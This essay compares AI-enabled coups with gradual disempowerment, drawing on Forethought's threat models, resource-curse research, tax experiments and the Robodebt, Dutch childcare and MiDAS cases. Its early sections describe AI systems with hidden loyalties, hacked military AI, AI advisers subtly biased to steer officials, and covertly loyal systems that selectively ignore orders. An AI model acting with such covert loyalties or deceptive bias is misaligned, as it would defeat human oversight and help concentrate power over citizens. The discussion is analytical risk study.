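Three of Forethought's paths to a coup require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. A leader might openly command the military AI, a developer might have built a hidden loyalty into it, or a group with superior AI might hack it. In a fourth path, somebody uses AI and automated factories to build a private force in secret. This path needs no prior deployment, but it is the most speculative of the four because it assumes AI could do much more.

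The other paths are older kinds of coup and executive takeover in which AI gives the plotter an advantage. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a group that controlled it could have it tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded, a more convincing version of Singh's broadcast. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. A president could use cheap AI labour to check every tax return and building permit of the opposition's donors, and each check might be lawful.

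Davidson regards mature democracies as fairly safe from military coups but less safe from leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, citing Venezuela and Hungary. Such leaders still need many people to carry out their policies, so they have to offer justifications their supporters can accept. A leader who could replace those supporters with AI would need fewer justifications.

AI could also help coup leaders keep power after they seize it. In Ghana, a military government once gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were dissatisfied, and the country could not function well without them. Davidson worries that powerful enough AI could do the work of people who refuse to cooperate, so a coup that would once have collapsed within a year or two might last.

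In their dataset of coups, Powell and Thyne (2011) count only attempts by elites who belong to the state apparatus. A company executive's takeover of a country would not meet that definition, but it would count as a coup under the broader definition used here, which does not require plotters to hold office.

### Objections to the coup argument

Armies tend to buy new technology slowly, and existing suppliers benefit from the delay. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar agreed that procurement can be very slow, but pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, partly because the United States feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Slow adoption worries her more, because an army with little experience of vetting AI might suddenly have to buy a lot of it. She would prefer a steady, medium pace. Her argument is a good reply to anyone who expects slow procurement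 to solve the problem, although a slow decade would at least give parliaments time to write rules.

Rival AI projects should help too. A company could examine a competitor's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army could buy from several suppliers so that no single supplier could disable or command everything. Davidson and his co-authors agree that the danger is much higher with only one leading project, but still consider it serious with several. Competition would help most against hacking and secret loyalty, and much less against a president who openly told every supplier to build machines that obeyed him, because he would not need better AI than anyone else. Davidson says this path could work by itself, since the strategy is too obvious to require a brilliant AI adviser.

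Many people would see the danger of such an order. Judges, journalists, opposition parties and most generals stand to lose from a coup, and Davidson expects some of them to object loudly. But he says a leader with enough supporters and a record of punishing opponents might push the order through anyway, especially during a war scare. This is more plausible where the courts are already weak. Hadshar says a lot depends on the strength of a country's institutions and on whether backsliding has already begun, so opposition may stop such an order in only some democracies.

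Developers could also train AI to refuse to take part in a coup. A drone that would not surround a parliament would restore some of the protection that soldiers now provide. Forethought recommends building systems that follow the law, but in a constitutional crisis the president and the supreme court may disagree about what the law is, and the system would have to choose between them. A leader might also obtain a version without the restrictions, or use AI to write a legal justification good enough to get the system to comply. Perhaps the hardest case is a leader who breaks no law. If a parliamentary majority lowered the retirement age for judges to force some of them out, a law-abiding AI system would help carry out the dismissals.

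### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar has also described how a few people could come to rule without seizing power. Her scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* begins in 2029, when a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Chinese competitors are only months behind. The US government responds by merging all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

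By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would control 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that if she blocks it, China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse. The models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced AI cannot detect the bias. When citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which Apex or Paradox built, the advisers argue persuasively for the merger, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the economy has tripled, and the executives could take over the council by force, but they don't need to because their systems draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options.

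In the interview, Hadshar described a version in which elections continue. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment.

Neither story is quite gradual disempowerment, because somebody benefits from each step and at least partly steers it, and neither is a coup, because nobody uses force. Hadshar thinks power is most likely to become extremely concentrated when people seize particular institutions while wealth accumulates in few hands and the public becomes less able to understand events. Each of these makes the others easier. She and Davidson both take all three seriously, but she gives somewhat less weight than he does to seizures of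 power and more to wealth and public understanding.

For the scenario to work, the bias in Apex's models has to be large enough to change a president's mind but small enough that no economist finds it for several years. Universities, foreign governments and Apex's competitors would all have reasons to look for it. Hadshar would presumably answer that events would move too fast for them and that they would rely on weaker AI. That could be true, but a sceptic would want her to show it.

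*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of control that helps to compare such cases: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Control in this sense always belongs to someone in particular, at a specific level, and one group can have it while another has lost it. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it.

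By this definition, a government's control can grow while its people's control shrinks. If AI let a tax office find every undeclared payment and let the police anticipate every march, ministers would achieve more of their goals than before, while citizens who wanted a different tax law would achieve fewer of theirs. Asking whether "humanity" still controlled that country would miss this shift from citizens to ministers. In the second opening scenario, by contrast, voters lost control over where homes were built, but the housing minister did not gain it.

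### The routes compared

The table compares the two routes, with executive takeover between them. It describes typical cases, and there are exceptions in almost every row.

| | AI-enabled coup | Executive takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A small group plans it | An elected leader plans it | Nobody needs to plan it |
| Speed | Hours or days, perhaps after years of preparation | Months or years | Probably years or decades |
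| Visibility | Preparation may be secret, but the seizure is usually obvious | The steps are mostly public, but people disagree about where they lead | Each purchase looks ordinary, and the overall loss is hard to see |
| Breach of law | Yes | Often none until late | None needed |
| Who rules afterwards | The plotters, if their AI really obeys them | The leader | Owners and officials, or possibly no human |
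| Chances of reversal | Good in the past if society refused to cooperate, much worse if AI can replace those who refuse | Harder to reverse than a coup, on past evidence about how long leaders last | Legal at every stage, but people may lose the skills and leverage to do it |
| AI that obeys its owner | Helps the plotters | Helps the leader | Helps owners and officials keep control, but not necessarily citizens |
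| AI that obeys the law | Gets in the way | Gets in the way only of illegal steps | Makes little difference |

The difference in visibility is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Hadshar suggests that somebody with secretly loyal systems inside a government might never seize a radio station. They could instead have the systems follow some orders and ignore others, and officials might blame incompetence or a software fault. The takeover would still rest on force, but the public couldn't say when it happened, and to a citizen it would look much like the housing ministry case.

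Takeovers by sitting leaders have historically been harder to reverse than coups. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which covers takeovers from 1945 to 2024, compares leaders who came to power through coups with those who illegally extended their power while in office, which it calls autocoups. It finds that coup leaders had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal. A likely reason is that a leader already in office keeps more of the state's existing supporters, while a general who seizes power shows other generals that a coup can work. Obedient machines would weaken both explanations, so this difference may be a poor guide to coups that use AI.

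Strikes and uprisings would be weak against such machines, and Hadshar gives another reason to expect a ruler who has them to last, which is that AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's aims after the ruler dies. Gradual disempowerment leaves more time and more legal ways to respond than a coup does, since a parliament could still vote to hire planners, tax the machines or shut a system down. But it lacks an event that makes people act and a visible target like the tanks that the Turkish crowds surrounded.

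The last two rows of the table separate two things that people often mean by well-aligned AI. One is AI that does what its owner wants. This kind of alignment makes a coup more dependable, and Davidson accepts that the risk would rise if people widely knew that the problem had been solved. A president who knew that his drones might turn on him would be unwise to rely on them for a coup. But if he wrongly believed that they were loyal, he might use them to take power and then lose it to them. Failing to align AI is therefore a weak safeguard against coups, because it deters only leaders who know about the failure.

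If a well-aligned AI is one that obeys the law, it is a real obstacle to the president with the armed drones. It would make little difference at the housing ministry, because nobody there gives an illegal order and an AI that followed every law would still recommend the south.

### How one route leads to the other

Both routes depend on people no longer being needed. In a coup, plotters could manage without soldiers and civil servants, while in gradual disempowerment, governments could manage without workers and taxpayers. The same purchase often reduces both kinds of dependence, as when a government buys patrol drones only to save money on police.

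A rough calculation shows how much this could matter to a later plotter. Suppose a coup needs ten units to carry out its orders, and each commander has a 30% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If obedient machines replace seven of the units, only three commanders can refuse, and the chance that all three obey is 0.7³, or 34%. The true figures would be different because real commanders watch one another, as Singh's work shows, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. But a government could make most of these replacements through ordinary budget decisions, long before anybody planned a coup.

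Gradual automation would also leave the public less able to resist a coup. Davidson and his co-authors expect this to happen once AI companies, rather than citizens, fund the government. The strike that once cost the rulers 70 and later 15 would also cost a new dictator 15. Job losses and disputes over AI could add to the danger by causing the kind of upheaval that researchers have linked to coups and democratic backsliding.

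An executive takeover can be the step between gradual disempowerment and a coup. Suppose a government has automated its tax office, its benefits agency and half its police, all for good reasons, and the country then elects a president who wants to stay in power. Earlier presidents who wanted this would have had to fill these offices with loyalists, some of whom would have leaked the plan or refused to go along. The new president may only need to change the systems' instructions, and some of the changes may be legal. If he then cancels an election and sends drones to clear protesters from a public square, the takeover has become a coup.

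A coup can also lead to gradual disempowerment. Forethought warns that a ruler who had seized power with human allies could later replace them with AI, so that he no longer depended on them. Each replacement would make him more secure against rivals but more reliant on systems he may not understand. After ten years he might be approving recommendations much as the housing minister does. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this, but Davidson's rough notes on their paper suggest he would expect loyal AI to warn the ruler in time. Either outcome would make little difference to citizens, who would already have lost their say in the coup.

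### One risk or two

The case for treating the two routes as a single risk is that they share a cause, reinforce each other, and could leave citizens in the same position. Hadshar's stories are hard to place in either category, which suggests that real events might be too. A researcher who studied only coups could overlook a country automating its police, ministries and tax base. Studying only gradual disempowerment might lead a researcher to treat a president who exploits that automation as a separate problem, when he is one of its likelier consequences.

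One reason to treat the two routes separately is that a coup requires someone to intend it, while gradual disempowerment does not. Courts can try a plotter, auditors can look for a hidden loyalty, and officers can swear to refuse illegal orders, but none of these safeguards applies when many agencies each buy software for sensible reasons. There are also hundreds of past coups to study, whereas nobody has yet seen a society in which most human work was unnecessary. A person could reasonably believe that only one of the dangers is real. For instance, someone who expects armies to keep human soldiers might doubt that AI makes coups easier but still worry that governments will rely less on taxing people's work.

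A remedy for gradual disempowerment can also make a coup easier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives much of gradual disempowerment, and a country could ease that competition by putting all its advanced AI development into a single national project. Davidson and colleagues agree that this could reduce racing, but they advise governments to avoid it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Under such a project, the army and the ministries would depend on one supplier for all their AI, and no outside group would have systems good enough to check whom that AI obeyed.

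## Historical studies of whether states that depend less on citizens listen to them less

If the arguments about gradual disempowerment and a coup are right, a government that can do without its citizens will listen to them less. Researchers can't test this directly, because no country has replaced its workers, soldiers and taxpayers all together. But some governments have come to need one of these groups much less. Oil revenue has let some states hardly tax their citizens, and long-range weapons have let great powers shrink their armies. Researchers have also run experiments in which some people face a tax and others don't.

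### Oil money and dictatorship

Kulveit and colleagues liken AI-funded governments to oil-funded ones. The latter are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens' work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) uses Hazem Beblawi's definition, in which the money comes from foreigners, goes straight to the state, and is earned with the help of only a few of the country's people. Such a state can keep taxes low, and the theory holds that people who pay little tax will demand little say in government. Scholars condensed this into "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan (Smith and Waldner, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*).

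Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and asked whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the government's score five years later. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and its earlier score. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its profits mostly go to private owners.

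Ross also tested why oil was linked to less democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people, firms and goods were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced oil's apparent effect by only 17%. The link with taxes also disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead. Military spending accounted for another small part of the effect. Ross called these tests suggestive, partly because so much data was missing. A state's need for taxes is the part of the oil explanation that most resembles the argument about AI, so these tests support the relevance argument less than the main result does.

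A country can also be both oil-rich and autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Perhaps it always had weak courts, which deterred every investor except oil companies. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons with data going back to 1800 in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy. They judged that natural resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of 53 countries that relied on them, and might have harmed it in the other eight.

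Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed their data and objected that most of it came from years when hardly any country produced oil. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth per person in a year, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. The 53 countries also lacked a comparison group. If oil producers rose from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale while other countries rose from 2 to 7, a researcher looking only at the producers would conclude that oil was harmless.

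Andersen and Ross then separated the years before and after 1980. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person counted as producers. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms from the handful of foreign companies that had kept most of the profits.

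This timing supports the relevance argument better than the overall correlation does. Oil had little effect on politics while foreign firms kept the money and a large effect once rulers had it. But oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, and after 1980 the end of the Cold War helped many countries without oil to become democracies. Both could have widened the gap between countries with and without oil, whatever governments did about taxes.

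Most later work supports Andersen and Ross's conclusion. Lall corrected for missing data and reached the same conclusion about the years after nationalisation. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, though the link varied between regions and institutions. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, argues that the link does not arise because dictators pump more oil. He says companies explore less in badly governed countries because their investments are less safe there, which should make any harm oil does to democracy look smaller than it is.

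Another test of the theory is what happens when oil production declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

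That is the order of events the theory predicts, and it is hard to explain by a country's fixed culture or history, which would not change in the year its oil production peaked. But the gain looks smaller when compared with countries that never had oil. Producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind those countries before the peak, and afterwards roughly kept pace without catching up. Andersen and colleagues were also cautious about causes, since other events could have coincided with the peaks.

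Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general oil curse. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. In their view, any curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect that the comparison is biased, because small oil-rich states survived while similar territories without oil presumably became parts of larger countries. When they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse.

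Ross's first study offers some support for both sides of this dispute. Controlling for the Arabian Peninsula cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant. Oil money probably helps existing dictators to survive, with the Gulf as the extreme case. Ross's *The Oil Curse* reports that by 2012 oil-rich countries were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. The evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Ross's 2015 review found some studies in which oil made democracies more stable, others in which it had no such effect, and a few in which it helped rich democracies and harmed poor ones. For people worried about AI in established democracies, this uncertainty is the most important gap in the research.

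### Why Norway and the Gulf states differ

Norway has a great deal of oil and incomes comparable to those in the richest Gulf states, but unlike Qataris and Emiratis, Norwegians can vote their government out. The most common explanation is that Norway became a democracy before it found oil. Its parliament had won control over the government by 1884, and women and men could both vote by 1913. When companies made the first big oil discovery in Norwegian waters in 1969, the country already had parties, courts, unions and newspapers that could question how the government spent the money.

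In the Gulf, oil arrived while ruling families were still building their states. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar had been accountable to local merchants, and Ross cites research by the political scientist Jill Crystal showing that oil made them less so. Smith and Waldner add that the Arabian Peninsula had no large class of landlords or peasants, and not much of a state before the middle of the twentieth century. Few groups could therefore bargain with a ruler who suddenly became rich.

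*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, a study published by the UN research institute UNU-WIDER, supports the explanation from timing. It compares each of twelve countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of countries that had no shock but had similar characteristics beforehand. In most cases, the country with oil became less democratic than its comparison in the long run, but oil did not harm democracy in countries that were already highly democratic. The evidence is limited because the study covers only twelve cases, and even fewer of them were strong democracies.

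Norway also depends less on oil. In 1995, fuel exports equalled about 13% of its economy, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. Norwegians pay substantial taxes on their wages and purchases, and the government puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about what the fund is expected to earn. Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can manage a large income that its citizens didn't work for. It is weaker evidence that a democracy could survive without needing its citizens' work, because the Norwegian state never stopped relying on nurses, engineers and conscripts.

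Even a strong constitution does not remove every effect of windfall revenue. Ross's review describes studies of local government in several countries, including Brazil, India and the United States, which found that windfalls helped officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, extra transfers from the central government also led to less educated candidates for mayor. In mineral-rich parts of India, rises in world mineral prices led to more wins by candidates with criminal records. People in these places could still vote, but their elections became a weaker check on those in power.

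The Gulf states come closer to the imagined AI economy. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work in private firms, so the state can do without most of its citizens' labour as well as their taxes. Irwin and colleagues cite Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings about AI. But Gulf citizens generally receive free health care, subsidies and well-paid government jobs, so their position is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

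The foreign workers are a problem for the relevance argument. The Gulf economies could not run without them, yet they can't vote and have few ways to press demands, because the state can deport anyone who organises a strike and recruit a replacement abroad. Being needed as a group gives people influence only if they can withhold their work without being replaced one at a time. Kuwait also doesn't fit the argument well. It had similar oil wealth and relied on foreign labour too, but for much of the period from 1963 until the emir suspended parliament in 2024, it had an elected parliament that could question ministers.

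Drago and Laine think AI could replace soldiers and civil servants. Oil has never done that, so every oil-rich ruler has still had to keep them loyal. The evidence from oil states could therefore understate what AI would do to a dictatorship. It might overstate the danger to a democracy, because few of the countries that became dependent on oil had strong democratic institutions beforehand.

### Experiments on taxes and political demands

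Comparisons between countries can't show whether paying tax changes how a person behaves. Jonathan Weigel tested this in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, for *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). The provincial government was about to collect property tax from most residents for the first time, and Weigel randomised which of 356 neighbourhoods the collectors visited. Compliance was 11.6% in the neighbourhoods they visited and 0.1% elsewhere.

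Residents could then attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government's performance. Participation was about 5 percentage points, or roughly a third, higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, even though taking part cost the average person about a day's household income. Only about one in nine owners had paid the tax, so being asked by the state to pay may have mattered as much as paying.

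Laura Paler ran an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Blora, a district of Indonesia. Some received a "taxation" treatment and others a "windfall" treatment, so the two groups had different reasons to think of public money as their own. According to Ross's review, the taxation treatment led people to monitor officials more, but the windfall treatment did not.

Lucy Martin's *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (2014) used laboratory games in Uganda to study why tax might have this effect. One player, the leader, divided a common fund, and another, the citizen, could give up some money to punish the leader for keeping too much. Citizens were more willing to punish when the fund came out of their own earnings than when it came from outside. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. On this account, a person who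 has lost 10 to tax may demand a larger benefit from the government than a person who never had the 10.

The three experiments make it plausible that people demand less of a government that doesn't tax them. Survey evidence supports this. Ross's review cites a study of 15 African countries in which people living under growing resource revenue saw less tax enforcement and showed less demand for democratic government. It's less clear that rulers give in to such demands. In his 2001 paper, Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy. Weigel, Paler and Martin measured what citizens did, mostly over a short time, and none could observe a government becoming more democratic as a result.

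Applying these results to AI raises a further difficulty. Someone in Kananga who escapes property tax still earns a living independently of the state, but a citizen of an automated country might pay no tax because her entire income came from the state. She would then have every reason to watch the government closely. If it cut her monthly payment from 2,000 to 1,800, she would surely feel that as a loss, and Martin's mechanism suggests she would be angry. The experiments are better evidence of whether she would object to a minister wasting money that never passed through her hands.

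### Armies and the vote

Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues follow, argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects. In his account, kings needed men, money and supplies to fight and met resistance when they simply took them, so they conceded rights and representation in exchange. Over time, these bargains helped to produce parliaments and public services.

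If Tilly is right, it matters what makes a state want a large army. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and feed them, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. They also found that the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the nation in arms, made little difference to the share of their populations that states mobilised.

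This is good evidence that technology can create a state's need for ordinary people and later remove it. But the study measures the size of armies, not the rights of the people in them. In separate work, Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that mobilised for the First World War raised their top rates of income tax much more than countries that stayed out. They read this as a concession to the idea that if poor men had to risk their lives, the rich should give up their money. Top tax rates have fallen a long way since the age of mass armies ended, which fits this explanation, although the cuts had many other causes.

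Voting rights have lasted better. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting young men for the Vietnam War and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended in 1973, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain and France also ended conscription without taking the vote from anyone. Rights that citizens won when the state needed their help can evidently outlast that need by decades, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites grant votes would predict.

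Military service and political rights were never closely linked. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century, but from 1849 to 1918 its elections gave more weight to the votes of those who paid more tax. Black Americans fought in the Second World War, but southern states still kept most of their Black citizens from voting afterwards. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in any army. Moral argument, party competition and organised protest must have caused some of the gains in rights that Tilly attributes to military need.

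Established democracies have also extended rights to people who contributed neither work nor military service. Until 1918, Britain barred people who received poor relief from voting, on the theory that people living on public money should not decide how it was spent. Parliament dropped the rule in the same act that gave the vote to nearly all men and many women. Today an unemployed or severely disabled person has the same vote as a surgeon, which is hard to explain by what the state gains from them.

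The history of the vote therefore gives some reason for optimism about democracy, with one large reservation. When armies shrank, governments still needed former conscripts to work in factories and offices and still taxed their pay, and those workers could join unions. Nobody knows whether the vote would have survived so easily if they had lost their jobs at the same time.

### Whose preferences policy follows now

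Judging how much influence citizens could lose to AI requires some idea of how much they have now. The best-known estimate comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed changes to US policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared the views of people on middle incomes, people richer than 90% of the population, and organised interest groups.

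Gilens and Page found that the views of the affluent and of interest groups each had a clear effect on US policy. After allowing for both, they found that the views of people on middle incomes had almost no effect. A policy change that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with about 45% for one that four in five supported. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page hadn't used that word for their result.

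Critics mostly accept the data but dispute the conclusion. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people because they and the affluent usually want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups disagreed in only about one in ten cases, and that the rich got their way in just over half of those. Gilens has defended the original finding and says the affluent do better when the disagreement is large. Neither side has much evidence on issues that pollsters never asked about, such as obscure tax rules, where lobbyists may have most success.

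If Gilens and Page are right, their result counts against the relevance argument. The American government depended heavily on the taxes and labour of middle-income people in those decades, yet those people's preferences apparently had little independent influence on policy. A government that needs its citizens may provide broad things, such as schools and a working economy, without giving them much say over particular laws. The result counts equally against the hope that elections alone would protect people after automation, since Americans had elections throughout.

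If the critics are right, ordinary people do reasonably well, but partly because richer people agree with them. Gilens and Page acknowledge this and call it democracy by coincidence. The affluent people in their data were mostly well-paid professionals and managers who worked for a living, paid income tax and sent their children to schools that needed teachers, so they shared many interests with lower-paid workers. AI could change that if the affluent came to live on the profits of automated firms while everyone else lived on state payments. The two groups would then have opposite interests in the size of those payments, and might disagree about far more than one proposal in ten.

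## Records of automated decisions in government

Oil money and long-range weapons changed what some governments needed from their citizens, but human officials still assessed taxes and paid benefits. In the 2010s, several agencies handed such decisions to software. Courts and official inquiries later worked out what had gone wrong in three of the worst cases, in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. Two of the systems followed fixed rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator, and the Dutch one used a basic statistical model to choose whom to investigate. None was advanced AI, so we can learn little from these cases about what AI can do, but they are good evidence of how citizens fare when they have to contest an automated decision.

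### Robodebt

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records that the benefits agency used gave only yearly pay. Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019, guessed the fortnightly figures from the yearly one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

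1. The system divided a person's yearly pay equally among the fortnights of the year.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
4. If the person could not prove it, the agency demanded some of the benefit back.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June, correctly reporting no income. The system would average her A$26,000 over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat her as having hidden that amount every fortnight for the six months she was on benefits. An expert who advised the later royal commission wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

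The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That is roughly 100,000 people a year, compared with about 20,000 mismatches that staff reviewed for each year before the scheme, according to passages of the royal commission's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia. Those earlier reviews had probably found most of the real overpayments.

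Anyone could object in principle, but people had to find payslips from as far back as 2010, and the court noted that many were vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand the claim against them. Someone who had tried to help one recipient told a Senate inquiry, in testimony reproduced by Barnold Law (2022), that agency staff had said the computer was making the debt-collection calls and nobody could override it. The staff could only offer to reduce the debt.

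People who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia says many first-level decisions rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. The tribunal did not routinely publish those decisions, so a win usually helped only the person who appealed.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. By the end of 2016 the press was attacking the scheme, and in January 2017 the department paused it while the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, looked into it. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The department then restarted the scheme, which ended only after legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that parts of it were unlawful.

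An election led to the fullest investigation. The Labor party had promised a royal commission, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and set one up after winning in 2022. The commission's evidence allowed lawyers to reopen an earlier settlement of A$112 million. In June 2026, nearly seven years after the scheme ended, a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each.

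The records leave some doubt about how far anyone intended the harm. In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew Robodebt was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. The Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, though it judged the admissible evidence too weak for prosecution. One had misled the Ombudsman, and the other had misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet. Nobody seems to have set out to take power from benefit recipients, but a well-meant purchase of software doesn't fully explain Robodebt, because people hid its flaws from those who could have stopped it.

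### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past cases, to score applications and select many of the parents it investigated. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored highly. If the official found an error, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, a harsh law allowed the office to stop the allowance and reclaim everything it had paid.

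The Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple from whom the tax office demanded €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, their debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The same article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the first article puts the number at over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of those families would have stayed together without the debts.

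Parents struggled to contest the accusations partly because, as NL Times (2020) reported, the tax office stopped their allowance without giving reasons. If they didn't know which form was wrong, they couldn't easily correct it. Going to court helped little, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that a small error could justify reclaiming the whole allowance.

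The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) blamed all three branches of government. It found that parliament had passed poor laws, agencies had broken the law, and the administrative courts had ignored devastating results they knew about. It also criticised journalists and members of parliament for demanding tougher action against fraud, and found that the prospect of recovering money gave agencies a reason to look for fraud where there was none.

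A lawyer, journalists and politicians helped to end the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The lawyer kept pressing the parents' case, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. A first parliamentary report in December 2020 led the cabinet to resign in January 2021, but two months later the prime minister's party came first in the election and he stayed in office. The 2024 inquiry warned that the underlying patterns remained and that "it could happen again tomorrow".

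### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency automated more of the process than either of the others. Its system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), could take a case from first suspicion to seizing someone's wages without any official looking at it. The agency badly needed money. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors had criticised it for failing to collect fraud penalties.

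*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and describes its steps. If an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It recorded intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply within ten days online or fourteen by post. Some answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The system then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If nobody appealed within thirty days, it began collection, taking the claimant's tax refunds and then part of their wages.

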